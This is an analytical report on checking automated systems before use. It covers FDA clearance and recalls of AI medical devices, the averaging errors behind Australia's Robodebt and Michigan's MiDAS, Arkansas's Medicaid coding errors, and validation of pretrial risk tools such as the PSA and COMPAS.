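*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found some support for the idea that clearance without clinical testing lets weak products through. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

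The researchers allowed for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the list of 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of those combining software with hardware, against 2.1% of software-only products. A scanner can have a mechanical fault that a study of its AI would not reveal.

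The unadjusted figures show that manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose summaries lacked this information. After adjusting for hardware and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information about a study raised the rate of recall by 39%. But the 95% interval ran from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase, so the data are compatible with no effect. The paper nevertheless describes this as a higher risk, because Ren and colleagues required only an 80% probability that the effect was in that direction.

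The model may also have adjusted for too much. It included problems that users reported after release, such as misuse and faulty output. If poor testing leads to recalls by letting those problems through, adjusting for them would hide part of the effect of poor testing. On present evidence, a link between missing clinical studies and recalls is plausible, but the 2.8 figure probably overstates it.

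### The case for the 510(k) route

The best argument for the 510(k) route is that it lets the FDA ask for evidence in proportion to what is new in a product. Few people would want Digital Diagnostics to repeat a 900-patient trial before adding instructions to a screen. Shorter reviews also bring useful products to patients sooner, whereas the version tested in a long trial may be obsolete by the end, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge.

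Defenders also argue that many products are low risk and that a clinician makes the final decision. These arguments are stronger for some devices than for others. When software outlines a bone on an X-ray, a doctor can check the outline at a glance. IDx-DR and AEYE-DS are for clinics that may have no eye specialist, so a missed case may go unnoticed until the next screening. This risk is a good reason for the retinal controls to require more than a comparison of technical features.

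Critics have suggested ways to get better evidence while keeping clearance fast. The 950-device audit proposes requiring prospective evaluation or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Abulibdeh and colleagues would require prospective studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance and outcome trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. They defend the 500 minimum partly by noting that most of the registered trials were smaller, which does not show that 500 is enough. AEYE Health's study would have met the requirement even though its analysis included only 57 patients with the disease. A minimum number of patients with the disease would be more useful than a minimum number of participants.

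### Moving melanoma devices to a lower class

The FDA recently had to defend the 510(k) route against doubts from its own advisers. The case involved devices that give dermatologists extra information for deciding whether to biopsy a suspicious patch of skin. MelaFind, approved in 2011, photographs the patch at several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense, approved in 2017, measures the skin's electrical resistance. Both went through premarket approval as class III devices. In a March 2026 order that took effect on 24 April, the FDA moved this type of device into class II, so later makers can use 510(k).

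The FDA had consulted an advisory panel in July 2022. Most members did not think the agency had enough information to write adequate special controls, and several wanted prospective studies of real-world use. They were especially worried about false negatives, since a doctor who trusts one might leave a melanoma in place.

The FDA replied in the Federal Register that the law does not require real-world data before the agency writes special controls. It considered the MelaFind application, published research and its own records of recalls and adverse events sufficient. It also relied heavily on the fact that the devices are intended for physicians who are trained in diagnosing skin cancer, have already found a suspicious lesion and do not use the result as a diagnosis on its own. The new classification does not cover use by the public or for general screening.

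The panel did change the final rules. A maker now has to show that physicians are more accurate with the device than without it, and that the device alone detects at least 90% of lesions with high potential to spread. Testing must cover the range of ages, body sites and skin types among intended patients. The maker also has to collect data after release. These controls are tougher in two respects than the retinal ones, which set no minimum sensitivity and do not require makers to show that the software improves anyone's judgement.

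However, a maker can justify a sensitivity below the 90% minimum on clinical grounds, and the FDA can waive the duty to collect data after clearance if it finds the evidence before clearance strong enough. The lower class will be less demanding the more often the agency allows these exceptions.

### Software that needs no clearance

A clinician's involvement can also remove software from FDA review. Congress changed the definition of a medical device in December 2016 to exclude some software that supports clinical decisions, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Makers of excluded software do not have to show the FDA any evidence.

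The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

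The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. When only one treatment made sense, developers seemed to need to add alternatives that no doctor should choose. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the product meets the other conditions. But FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the agency has not changed its reading of the law, under which software still fails the third condition if it gives a specific output or directive. The product therefore remains a device legally, and the FDA could later decide to regulate it. The guidance also does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to make the first judgement about their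 own products.

Small differences in design can now determine whether anyone outside the company examines the evidence. Software that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and laboratory results can be exempt, according to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary. If it predicts an imminent event or uses additional inputs that nobody has validated, it becomes a regulated device. In radiology, a program that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings may escape enforcement, while one that reads the scan cannot, even though both could give a doctor the same wrong diagnosis.

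The fourth condition depends on whether a doctor can review the reasoning, and a doctor may not have time. The FDA partly recognises this. Its guidance says that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, though Covington points out that the guidance does not define "time-critical". The guidance also does not address AI, so developers still do not know how the FDA will apply the conditions to a chatbot that advises doctors or to AI-generated prescription renewals.

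## Checking that a benefits system applies the law correctly

Because benefits agencies mostly approve their own systems, their lawyers may be the only people who can stop an unlawful rule before it is applied to the public. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and Arkansas all used programs that contained a wrong rule or a coding error. These errors led to false debts, false findings of fraud and cuts to home care, and better predictions would not have prevented them.

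### How averaging creates a false debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. A Royal Commission later investigated it, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) includes the overview chapter of the commission's findings. The department compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income benefit recipients had declared. If the figures differed, it asked the recipient to explain the difference online.

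When recipients did not reply, sent nothing that Human Services accepted, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the program divided that figure evenly across the period of employment, which was often the whole financial year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, treated any excess payment as a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when their income is low. Averaging income across fortnights gives the correct figure for each one only if the person earned the same amount throughout.

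Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits in the second half, when they have no income. The employer has reported only the annual total.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Receiving benefit? | No | Yes |

The program now shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight of the claim. Under a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce the payment by A$450. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, although the person owes nothing. The program also understates income in the first half of the year, but this doesn't offset the false debt because the person received no benefit then.

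Accurate employment dates would prevent this debt but not all false debts. Under the same simplified rule, a casual worker who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose the full A$500 once. Averaging makes it look as if the worker earned A$1,000 in both fortnights and should have lost A$450 twice, which creates a false debt of A$400. With smaller earnings, averaging can instead hide a reduction that should have been made. Someone who earns A$200 and then nothing should lose A$50, but averaging gives A$100 a fortnight and no reduction.

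Professor Peter Whiteford analysed data supplied to the Royal Commission and found that, among the people affected, almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter. Many people had also received benefits for only part of the year.

### Why Human Services trusted the method

Human Services had far more discrepancies than it could investigate. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official reported in November 2014 that the latest year's tax data had produced matches for 260,000 people, while the department could review about 30,000 cases a year. The backlog for three earlier years was 866,857 cases. Officials estimated that clearing it would save A$1.2 billion, and the government had made reducing debt a priority.

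Australian agencies had used income averaging for more than 30 years when an investigation could not establish someone's fortnightly income. Before using it, an officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for pay details. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this older process had apparently led to few overestimates and few, if any, complaints.

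Robodebt still averaged income but removed the investigation that used to come first. Recipients now had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The long record of using averaging as a last resort was therefore poor evidence for using it by default.

In late 2014, Human Services staff ran a desk test in which they applied averaging to the backlog and recorded that debts rose by 13.06%. This should have prompted a closer look. Averaging makes some debts too large and others too small, so a net rise of 13% could hide much bigger errors in individual cases.

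### How the proposal reached Cabinet

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and legislation. In November 2014, its policy staff concluded that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and said they could not see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in court. In December, an in-house lawyer gave a one-sentence opinion that such debts might not be consistent with the law.

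Social Services sent its objections to Human Services on 20 January 2015, and officials from the two departments argued about them by telephone two days later. That afternoon a Human Services officer drafted a question asking the department's own lawyers whether anything prevented it from using averaged income in this way. Her superior told her to hold it because he thought the department was "very safe" on the policy advice it already had. SBS reported from the Royal Commission's hearings that Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 without explicitly asking whether averaging was lawful.

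In February, Human Services sent Scott Morrison, the social services minister, a brief stating that Social Services believed legislative change was necessary. Morrison agreed that officials should develop the proposal and keep working on the legal questions. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, later testified that her counterpart at Human Services had told her he wanted a version that needed no new legislation.

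On 27 February Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had his staff delete the description of averaging from the draft for Cabinet. They replaced it with a statement that the new approach would "not change how income is assessed", and marked the checklist to show that no legislation was needed. In its overview, the Royal Commission called the new statement false and noted that the number of cases stayed the same and the expected savings barely changed.

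Social Services' lawyers advised on 4 March that the wider package would need at least some legislation. Social Services asked Human Services to record this in the proposal, but Human Services did not. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials. It found too little admissible evidence to refer him for prosecution, and it found no corrupt conduct by Morrison. It also accepted that two of Withnell's colleagues may have sincerely believed that the existing law permitted averaging. A lawyer could have quickly checked whether that belief was correct if anyone had asked.

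### What the pilots could have shown

Human Services tried out the scheme in 2015 with a pilot and a manual version, then began a limited online release in July 2016. It moved to full release that September without properly evaluating the earlier stages. The last part of the limited release had involved about 1,000 people, but after the full release the department was soon sending 20,000 notices a week.

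In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some had moved house since claiming benefit, and others no longer checked their online accounts. Since the department used averaging when people did not respond, it could have predicted that averaging would be the normal outcome. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system.

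A proper evaluation would have compared the pilot debts with payslips. It would probably have shown that many debts were wrong, but a lawyer would still have had to say whether the department could lawfully rely on averaging when no payslips were available.

### Eight legal opinions

Lawyers gave advice on the scheme or related matters at least eight times. In several cases they answered a different question from the one that mattered, and officials did not act on some of the other advice.

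| Date | Lawyers | Question | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Social Services, in-house | Can a debt rest on averaged income? | It may not be consistent with the law | Human Services heard of the objection in January |
| January 2015 | Human Services, in-house | Can the department send notices that require action online, and apply the data if nobody responds? | The lawyers answered only these points | Nobody had asked about averaging |
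| 4 March 2015 | Social Services, in-house | Does the package need legislation? | At least some | Human Services left this out of the proposal |
| March 2015 | Australian Government Solicitor | Does the government have the power to spend the money? | Yes, with low constitutional risk | The proposal went ahead |
| Early 2017 | Social Services, in-house | Can the department use averaging as a last resort? | Yes, with no statute or case cited | Social Services gave the opinion to the Ombudsman |
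| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a private firm | Is averaging lawful? | No | The advice stayed in draft |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor | Can averaging prove the debt in a particular court case? | No | Human Services recalculated that debt and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Can averaged tax data alone prove a debt? | No | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

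The March 2015 opinion on spending powers established that the government could pay for the scheme, which is a separate question from whether the scheme calculated debts lawfully. Anyone who saw only the words "no legislation required" could have thought the opinion cleared both.

The 2017 opinion had a larger effect. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating after many press reports about false debts, including one about a young man's suicide. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and said that Human Services had since changed the process. The Royal Commission's overview describes this explanation as untrue, because the plan had always been to give recipients a chance to correct the data. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed this too as serious corrupt conduct, but again there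 was not enough admissible evidence for a prosecution.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the business rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

Appeals did not stop the robodebt scheme either. Some tribunal members cancelled debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily use them. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, put the share of robodebts that tribunals corrected at 0.05%.

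The Clayton Utz draft arrived about 15 months before the government stopped raising debts on averaged data alone. Two Federal Court cases forced the change, and the second ended with a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

The government reversed the debts by repaying A$746 million to about 381,000 people and writing off A$1.751 billion. It also paid A$112 million to settle a class action in 2020, and in September 2025 it agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation. The original budget package, of which Robodebt was the largest part, was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

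### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake with more serious accusations. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began deciding unemployment claims in October 2013. The state had been through a deep recession, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Michigan Public (2015) reported that officials credited MiDAS with saving money, speeding up claims and catching fraud.

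The state designed MiDAS, a US$47 million system, to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The system compared claims with wage records and sent a questionnaire to people whose records did not match. If someone did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud.

Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefit by the week. In many cases the agency spread the quarterly wages evenly across the weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job, averaging over 13 weeks would show wages of $500 in each of the eight weeks without work, and the claimant would appear to have hidden a job.

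The system made the same averaging error as Robodebt, but it also concluded that people had committed fraud. A mismatch in the records can suggest an overpayment, but it cannot show the intention to mislead that fraud requires. Ordinary software tests would have missed both problems if the specification contained them.

Government Technology reported that MiDAS made fraud findings without human backup until 7 August 2015, and that some of the cases went back to 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that 93% of the findings the state had reviewed so far were wrong.

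The 93% error rate covers only cases that the computer decided alone, though people often quote it for the whole system. The agency reviewed more than 20,000 of these cases in 2016. It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the remaining cases were overturned at the same rate, roughly two-thirds of all the findings were wrong.

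The agency also published its reasons for overturning the second group. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals, or about a third of all the cases reviewed. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and got new information. In 5%, it found that it had never overpaid the person, so there could have been no fraud.

The US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging as proof that someone worked in a particular week, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers were slow to do. Some claimants whose findings were reversed may therefore have broken the rules, but the agency had accused them without adequate evidence.

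The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases, because in many of them it had never collected the penalty. That figure leaves out most of the harm, since a person could spend years under a fraud finding without paying anything. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement with affected claimants in 2022, and Bridge Michigan reports that the state awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system.

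A state lawyer could have asked the Department of Labor about averaging before launch. Agency staff could also have obtained weekly wages from employers for a few hundred old claims and counted how often the averaged figures indicated work that had not happened.

### Coding errors in Arkansas

In Arkansas, the problem came from translating a method into code. The state's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled and older people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm so that decisions would depend less on which nurse made them. The algorithm used the answers to a long questionnaire to place each person in a category, and gave everyone in that category the same hours.

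Many people lost hours although their health had not improved, and a legal aid organisation sued. The lawsuit revealed two errors. A software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes, and a mistake in how cerebral palsy was coded had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice, not because of the coding errors. If the state had given proper notice, the judge might have upheld a rule that the software was applying wrongly.

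A general legal opinion on the algorithm would probably have missed these errors, since a lawyer would have read a description of the method and not the code. Testers could have found them by working out some people's hours by hand and comparing the results with the program's. They would have had to include several people with each diagnosis that affects the result, because a random sample could miss rare conditions. If one person in 500 had cerebral palsy, a random sample of 300 would more likely than not include nobody with the condition.

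Software can also be stricter than the law requires. Bednarz and Zalnieriute describe an app that Arkansas used to verify paid carers' visits. A federal rule required the state to verify these visits electronically. The app could record a breach when a carer left the property on an errand or went out with the disabled person. Arkansas could have exempted people who direct their own care or removed the optional location tracking, but it did neither.

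### Legal review as evidence

Some current rules would not require anyone to prove that a program like Robodebt is lawful. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry* that the scheme involved no AI, so a similar scheme in the United States would fall outside OMB's memo M-25-21. Canada's directive would cover such a scheme in Canada.

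The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would make legal advice harder to avoid or misuse:

- Every new policy proposal should state whether it needs legislative change to operate lawfully, separately from whether the government may spend the money.
- Any legal advice on that point should go with the proposal to other agencies and Cabinet ministers.
- The proposal should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it.
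- Within three months of receiving draft advice, a department should either have it finalised or record why not.
- Agencies should make the business rules and algorithms of automated systems available to independent experts.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process. Had they been in place in early 2015, the events of that period would have been much less likely, because ministers would have seen the advice itself instead of a tick in a checklist. But the recommendations depend on officials describing the system honestly. A lawyer who received the edited Cabinet proposal, with the references to averaging removed, could reasonably have approved it.

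An approver therefore needs to see the question put to the lawyer as well as the answer. The question should include the actual formula, a worked case such as the person with A$26,000 of income in half a year, and what the program does when someone doesn't reply. The opinion should cite the provision that permits each step. The 2017 opinion on averaging cited nothing, which was a good reason to get a second opinion.

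Re-running settled cases is the other easy check. Human Services already had suitable cases because it had been manually reviewing about 20,000 files a year, often with pay details from employers. A random sample of 300 would probably expose even a 1% error rate. If averaging caused errors as often as it invalidated Michigan's findings, the sample would contain about 100. Testers have to compare the cases one by one, because overpayments and underpayments can cancel out in the total.

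This check works only if the old decisions were right. In Michigan, staff had taken part in thousands of the cases that the agency later overturned because wages had been averaged. If testers had treated those decisions as correct, the program would have matched them and passed. The test file has to come from cases in which someone established the actual weekly or fortnightly income or a tribunal ruled on the law.

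## Checking predictions against past records in pretrial release

Testers can compare a program's output with the right answer to a settled benefits claim, but a pretrial risk score is a forecast. Researchers can only check whether people with high scores later missed court or were arrested more often than people with low scores. They have done this many times for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

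### How the PSA turns records into scores

A philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures paid two researchers, Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, to build the PSA, which they finished in 2013. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the development team gathered 1,515,051 cases from seven states, the federal courts and the District of Columbia, nearly 300 jurisdictions in all. They kept the 746,525 cases in which the defendant was released at some point before trial. From 960 candidate factors, they selected the nine that best predicted what happened after release. Answers from interviews did not improve the predictions, so court staff can complete the PSA from records alone.

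Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) lists the factors behind each of the three predictions in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020):

- **Failure to appear in court:** a pending charge at the time of arrest, any earlier conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and an older missed court date.
- **New arrest:** age, a pending charge, a missed court date in the past two years, an earlier sentence to incarceration, and earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions.
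- **New violent arrest:** a violent current offence, such an offence by someone aged 20 or under, a pending charge, any earlier conviction, and an earlier violent conviction.

The developers set the points using logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. They then rounded the results to make scoring easier, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). Total points range from 0 to 7 for failure to appear and from 0 to 13 for a new arrest. The tool converts each of these totals to a score from 1 to 6, and turns the points for violence into a yes-or-no flag. In the development data, 10% of people with the lowest new-arrest score got into new trouble before trial, compared with 55% of those with the highest.

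Each court system writes a matrix that translates PSA scores into suggested conditions, such as how often to report to an officer. The PSA itself does not recommend release or detention. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, the cells for the highest scores read "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions" until officials removed the reference to detention in April 2023. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) found that nearly 18% of the cases it examined fell into those cells. A study can find that the scores rank people well without testing whether the matrix attaches sensible consequences to them.

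### What an AUC of 0.71 means for a judge

Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, tested the PSA on about 10,900 cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. The AUC was 0.713 for failure to appear, 0.678 for a new arrest and 0.584 for the violence flag.

The first figure means that, about 71% of the time, a randomly chosen person who missed court would score higher than one who attended, counting ties as half. But a judge sees one defendant at a time and has to decide whether that defendant's score is high enough to matter. The study's results for each score show what would happen at different cut-offs.

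| Scores treated as high risk | People flagged | Flagged and missed court | Flagged but attended | Share of all missed-court cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 710 | 366 | 344 | 14% |
| 5 or 6 | 1,714 | 868 | 846 | 33% |
| 4 to 6 | 2,914 | 1,308 | 1,606 | 49% |
| 3 to 6 | 4,927 | 1,856 | 3,071 | 70% |

About 24% of the sample missed court, so a score of 5 or 6 roughly doubles the estimated risk. Such a score is useful to a judge deciding who should get a reminder call, but it is a weaker reason to jail someone, because about half of the people with those scores attended. Two-thirds of the people who missed court had scores of 4 or lower.

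The violence flag is much less informative. About 13% of the people it marked were later arrested or charged for a new violent offense, compared with 5% of the rest. It missed roughly seven in ten of the people who were later arrested or charged for one.

Researchers often summarise an AUC in one word, which can mislead. Severson and colleagues call anything from 0.64 to 0.70 "fair", but the same range is "good" in a study of Pennington County, South Dakota. Both scales cite work by the same researcher, Sarah Desmarais. A court that gets a "poor" result can keep using the tool, so neither scale sets a threshold for acceptance.

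### People who stayed in jail

Like the development data, every validation lacks outcomes for detained people, since nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed court. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge releases 60 of them, 15 of whom miss court. The recorded failure rate is 25%. The true rate for the score is 15% if all 40 detained people would have attended, and 55% if none would have.

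The direction of the error depends on why people stayed in jail. Judges hear about the evidence, the victim and the defendant's family, none of which the PSA uses. If they detain the high scorers who worry them most, the high scorers they release will look safer than high scorers in general, and the PSA may look less accurate than it is. If people stay in jail mainly because they can't afford bail, the high scorers who are released may be quite similar to those who are detained.

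Fulton County, Georgia, detained 13,965 people for their entire pretrial period in 2017 and 2018, according to the summary in APPR's *PSA Research*. Nearly 40% of those detained had one of the two lowest scores for failure to appear, while about 10% of those released had one of the two highest. Because of this overlap, researchers can observe released people at every score, but they still can't observe how the detained people would have behaved if released.

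Supervision also affects the results. Courts in the New Mexico sample ordered it in 39% of cases. If a high score leads to supervision and the supervision gets the defendant to court, the tool's prediction looks wrong in the records. Severson and colleagues adjusted for the level of supervision and still found that higher scores went with worse outcomes. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by scoring defendants from before a court adopted the tool, when the scores could not have influenced anyone's treatment.

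### A tool built on other places' records

The development data included no state-court cases from Georgia, New Mexico, South Dakota or California. A tool built elsewhere can fail locally because the people are different, police and prosecutors work differently, or local records define a missed appearance in another way.

*Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) lists twelve earlier validations of the PSA, none of which had rated any of its scores below "fair". But in Pennington County, the AUC for failure to appear in court was 0.55, barely better than chance. The share of people who missed court at each score differed greatly between the three sets of data.

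| Failure-to-appear score | Development data | New Mexico, two districts | Pennington County |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| 2 | 15% | 17% | 31% |
| 3 | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| 4 | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| 5 | 35% | 50% | 43% |
| 6 | 40% | 52% | 41% |

In New Mexico, the score ranked people in the right order of risk, but a judge who relied on the development figures would underestimate the risk of people with the highest scores. In Pennington County, the score barely separated people by risk. It worked tolerably for white defendants, with an AUC of 0.64. For Native Americans, who made up 63% of the sample, the AUC was 0.48, and those with the lowest score missed court more often than those with the highest.

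The county's records may explain part of this reversal. Its system stores only the first thing that goes wrong, so someone whom police arrest before a hearing never counts as having missed one. The two scores share several factors, which means that people likely to miss court also tend to be people likely to face arrest. Among Native Americans, 83% of cases ended in one event or the other, so arrests could have hidden many missed court dates. (Zottola and colleagues write in their summary that about two-thirds of all defendants attended court and avoided arrest, but their own counts put the share at about a quarter.)

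The study also covers only 4,570 of the county's 20,326 eligible cases. The records did not show which defendants assigned bail had paid it and gone free. Zottola and colleagues recommend that the county stop using the failure-to-appear score to set release conditions, and use it at most to offer voluntary help with getting to court. Their recommendation is sensible even if poor records caused some of the bad result, because the county has no evidence that the score works for most of the people it scores.

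### When courts validated the tool

Pennington County began using the PSA in 2018 and received this study in January 2025. Other places tested the tool sooner.

| Place | First use | Local validation | AUC, failure to appear | AUC, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton County, Georgia | December 2022 | January 2023, on cases from 2017 and 2018 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | June 2017 | November 2019, with a fuller study in 2021 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
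| Two other New Mexico districts | 2020 or later | December 2025 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Pennington County, South Dakota | 2018 | January 2025 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Fulton County followed the best order, adopting the tool as the testing was finishing. Researchers at RTI, a research institute, worked out what scores people booked into the jail in earlier years would have received, and compared those scores with what the people went on to do. Pierce County in Washington had RTI run the same kind of test before deciding whether to adopt the PSA. Both tests used existing records, so Pennington County could probably have learned much of what it now knows before scoring anyone, if its older records were good enough.

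RTI was not wholly independent, since its *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (2023) acknowledges Arnold Ventures' support for the research. RTI still reported weak results. In Pierce County, the score for failure to appear did worse than the other two, and RTI advised checking it again.

New Mexico had evidence on the PSA by 2019 from Bernalillo County, the first to use it, before the courts began extending it to other districts in about February 2020. By December 2025, 12 of the state's 13 districts were using it, but researchers on the statewide study could test its predictions in only two of the six districts they covered. Jail release logs were missing for at least 40% of cases, and many of the rest were handwritten or badly scanned, so the researchers had to cut 53,268 cases to 10,872. Race was missing for 65% of those, so they could not compare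 results by race. A court could discover problems like these before adoption by trying to assemble the records needed for a test.

Professional advice differs on when to validate a tool. APPR reports that researchers want a local test before first use, but Zottola and colleagues write that the test should happen within the first several years. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) recommends repeating the test every two or three years.

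SB 36, passed in 2019, requires California agencies to validate their pretrial tools. The original deadline of 1 January 2021 was later moved to 1 July. Agencies must validate the tools again at least every three years, as Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* explains. Under California Legislature's *SB36* (2019), an agency must use its own recent data or, if it has none, data from a similar place in California. The law's definition of "validate" covers both accuracy and bias, and Sacramento County Probation (2022) quotes it in its own study.

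This duty also came after the tools were in use. Researchers at the Public Policy Institute of California found that 49 of the state's 58 counties were using one in 2019, in a report reprinted in the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017). They warned that many counties might handle too few cases to test a tool alone, which is a good reason to let small counties use a neighbour's data. The definition requires agencies to measure accuracy and bias but sets no threshold for either, so an agency can comply even if the results it publishes are poor.

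### State v. Loomis

In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court had to decide whether judges could use COMPAS, a commercial tool that nobody had validated in the state. The case concerned sentencing, which comes after conviction. The state's corrections department had chosen COMPAS for statewide use in 2012.

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The risk assessment tool COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the score because its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret.

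In Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report to the judge that contains a COMPAS score must carry five warnings:

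- Northpointe has refused to disclose how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
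- Northpointe designed the tool for decisions by corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The evidence from other states was mixed. A New York study had found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. Researchers in California found no sound evidence in 2007 that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study reported that it scored 0.70, the conventional standard, for reoffending in general and lower for violence. The court wrote that it could not judge the science.

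The warnings are accurate but hard to act on. A judge who reads that no one has tested the tool in Wisconsin cannot tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. The warnings also set no deadline for the corrections department to complete a study. Loomis could check his answers to the 21 questions listed in his report, such as how many times police had arrested him, but not how the formula used them. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, so the court did not have to decide what to do about a sentence that depended on an unvalidated score.

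### The dispute over fairness

In May 2016, two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court recounts, ProPublica found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk by COMPAS, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated as low risk. Northpointe disputed this, arguing that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

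ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because they were measuring different things. ProPublica compared error rates, which are calculated by grouping people according to what they did and checking how the tool had scored them. Northpointe's defence concerned calibration, or how people with a given score went on to behave. A hypothetical tool that scores 1,000 people in each of two groups shows how the two measures can give different results.

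| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who face a new arrest | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged, and face a new arrest | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged, but face no new arrest | 160 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
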